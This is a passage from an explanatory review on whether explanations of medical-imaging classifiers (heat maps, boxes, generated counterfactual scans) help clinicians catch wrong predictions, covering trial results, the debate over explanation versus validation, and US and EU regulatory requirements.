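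The biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so clinicians should have found the flaw easy to spot. Their accuracy without any model was 73.0%. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The difference of 2.3 points was not significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations could still help by several points, but the observed improvement offset only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

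In the University of Michigan's version of the article, Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. They cannot tell from a highlighted bone that the model is responding to its density. A generated image in which the bones became denser as the prediction changed might make clearer what the model is responding to, as the shrinking port did, but the trial did not test such images.

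Another randomised experiment compared two kinds of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. One put boxes around the important regions, and the other showed a typical X-ray with the suggested diagnosis for comparison. The 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight cases, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. The table compares both experiments. For Jabbour's trial, "sound advice" means the standard model and "faulty advice" the biased one, and the percentages are calculated from the reported changes.

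| Clinicians | Explanation | Accuracy with sound advice | Accuracy with faulty advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians | None | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| | Highlighted image regions | 77.4% | 63.9% |
| 220 physicians | Boxes | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| | Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

With boxes, the physicians accepted correct advice more often and needed less time. They also agreed with wrong advice faster. The difference in accuracy with wrong advice was not significant, perhaps because each physician saw only two such cases. Across all eight cases, the physicians were about 75% accurate with boxes and about 70% accurate with typical X-rays. So when most of the advice is correct, an explanation can improve average accuracy without helping anyone catch an error.

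This experiment did not use a real classifier. Radiologists wrote the advice, drew the boxes and chose the comparison images. The results show how physicians react to different explanation formats, but because there was no model to explain, the explanations could not be faithful or unfaithful.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a better result for radiologists who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for X-rays with and without a lesion, was 79.1% with predictions alone and 83.8% with explanations. The interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 8.3 points. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain must come from X-rays without a lesion, where accuracy rose from about 68% to 77%. This would be expected if explanations helped radiologists dismiss false alarms, but some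 of those may have been the radiologists' own rather than the classifier's.

Several other experiments summarised by Ud Din and colleagues found no such gain:

- Jin and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on MRI. Accuracy was 82.5% without software, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with added saliency maps. The last step was not significant, and 31% of the decisions that people changed because of the maps became wrong.
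- In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy and did not affect trust.
- Among 92 radiologists who made 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without numerical information. People had designed these explanations by hand.
- Bergomi and colleagues (2025) found that ten clinicians followed the software 86% of the time, in a study that included deliberately wrong predictions.

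Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians a COVID-19 classifier with heat maps during their normal work. The physicians did not change their diagnoses, so any faulty advice caused no errors, but the system also had no diagnostic benefit.

An explanation may expose errors well even if people dislike it. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews in which radiologists had the most trust in explanations that followed clinical reasoning. Marking individual lesions helped them catch local errors, but not mistakes in how the software combined the lesions into a cancer stage. An abstract display scored poorly for usefulness, but radiologists lost confidence when it revealed errors in the overall decision. That loss of confidence is desirable, although it would lower the display's score in a satisfaction survey.

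An explanation that matches the clinician's own reasons can also raise trust, but the only available measurement shows a small effect. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features that clinicians and software named for the same lesion. When both reached the same diagnosis, the correlation between trust and the overlap in these features was 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

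### Diagnostic accuracy with generated images

None of the generated-image studies described so far measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without the altered scan, though such a trial may exist elsewhere.

Ud Din and colleagues class five studies as counterfactual, and three of these explicitly measured decisions or accuracy. One is GANterfactual. Another, from 2025, gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis and found better accuracy, but such evidence is a different kind of explanation from a redrawn scan. The review's tables list the third without describing its result.

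In their review, Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples, including counterfactuals, more promising than heat maps because they make clinicians compare alternatives. The idea is reasonable, but they cite GANterfactual as their strongest evidence and count its 118 participants as clinicians, although they also acknowledge that the participants were not experts. The claim that comparing generated images protects clinicians from wrong predictions is still a hypothesis.

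### Explanation or validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanations cannot assure a clinician that a particular prediction is right. A heat map marks a region but doesn't show what in it mattered, so clinicians have to guess, and they tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. The explanation may also be wrong, and the clinician has no way of knowing when. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation, testing the classifier on many patients, including some from other hospitals. They accept explanations for finding faults during development and audits, but they do not want regulators to require them for clinical use.

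Generated images leave less to guess about what the classifier relied on, but even a perfectly faithful one can fail to reveal an error. If a classifier mistakes a harmless scar for cancer because both have spiky margins, a version of the scan altered to look benign to the classifier will correctly show a smoother margin. The radiologist will see a sensible reason for the prediction and may not realise it is wrong.

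An odd explanation does not prove that the prediction is wrong either. Suppose a classifier's positive predictions are right 80% of the time, and the explanation looks odd for 30% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones. The share of wrong predictions among the odd-looking cases is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 43\%$$

In this invented example, a radiologist who rejected every prediction with an odd explanation would reject more right predictions than wrong ones. An odd explanation would still be a good reason to look at the scan again, since the chance of an error more than doubles when the explanation is odd. Nobody has measured the real rates for altered scans.

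Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, call the choice between validation and transparency artificial, because a developer can provide both and each gives the user more grounds for judging a recommendation. But they share the concern about missing evidence, since only three of the 68 studies they reviewed tested explanations with their intended users.

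*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* replies that clinicians can use explanations to find spurious correlations. In its example, a model predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest, so its predictions could become wrong if visiting habits changed. This is a good reason to involve clinicians, but the discovery came from examining the model's general behaviour, not a decision about one patient. Ghassemi and colleagues already accept the use of explanations to examine a model's general behaviour.

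Validation can show that a classifier is unreliable without showing why, as with the COVID-19 classifiers that DeGrave rebuilt. It also gives only averages, so a classifier that is right for 90% of patients may be wrong for the one in front of the radiologist. Breaking the results down by age or scanner only narrows the group. Researchers still disagree about whether any current explanation can help with that single patient, and the trials so far support Ghassemi and colleagues, who doubt that it can.

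### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, decision-support software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Congress created this exemption in December 2016 but excluded software that analyses medical images, so an imaging classifier is still regulated as a device, however well its developer explains it.

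In June 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The agencies ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available. In draft guidance on AI-enabled device software from January 2025, the FDA warns that badly designed explanation tools can mislead users and recommends that manufacturers test them. The guidance does not prescribe a test of faithfulness and, as a draft, creates no obligation.

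The EU's binding AI Act classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic imaging software. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can do to explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. After a postponement in 2026, these duties apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

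Neither the FDA texts nor the AI Act requires evidence that an explanation is faithful. Article 15 of the Act requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no separate standard for its explanations. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but that right covers a separate list of high-risk uses and does not apply to software merely because it is a medical device. A manufacturer could meet the transparency duties with clear instructions and performance figures, without providing altered images.
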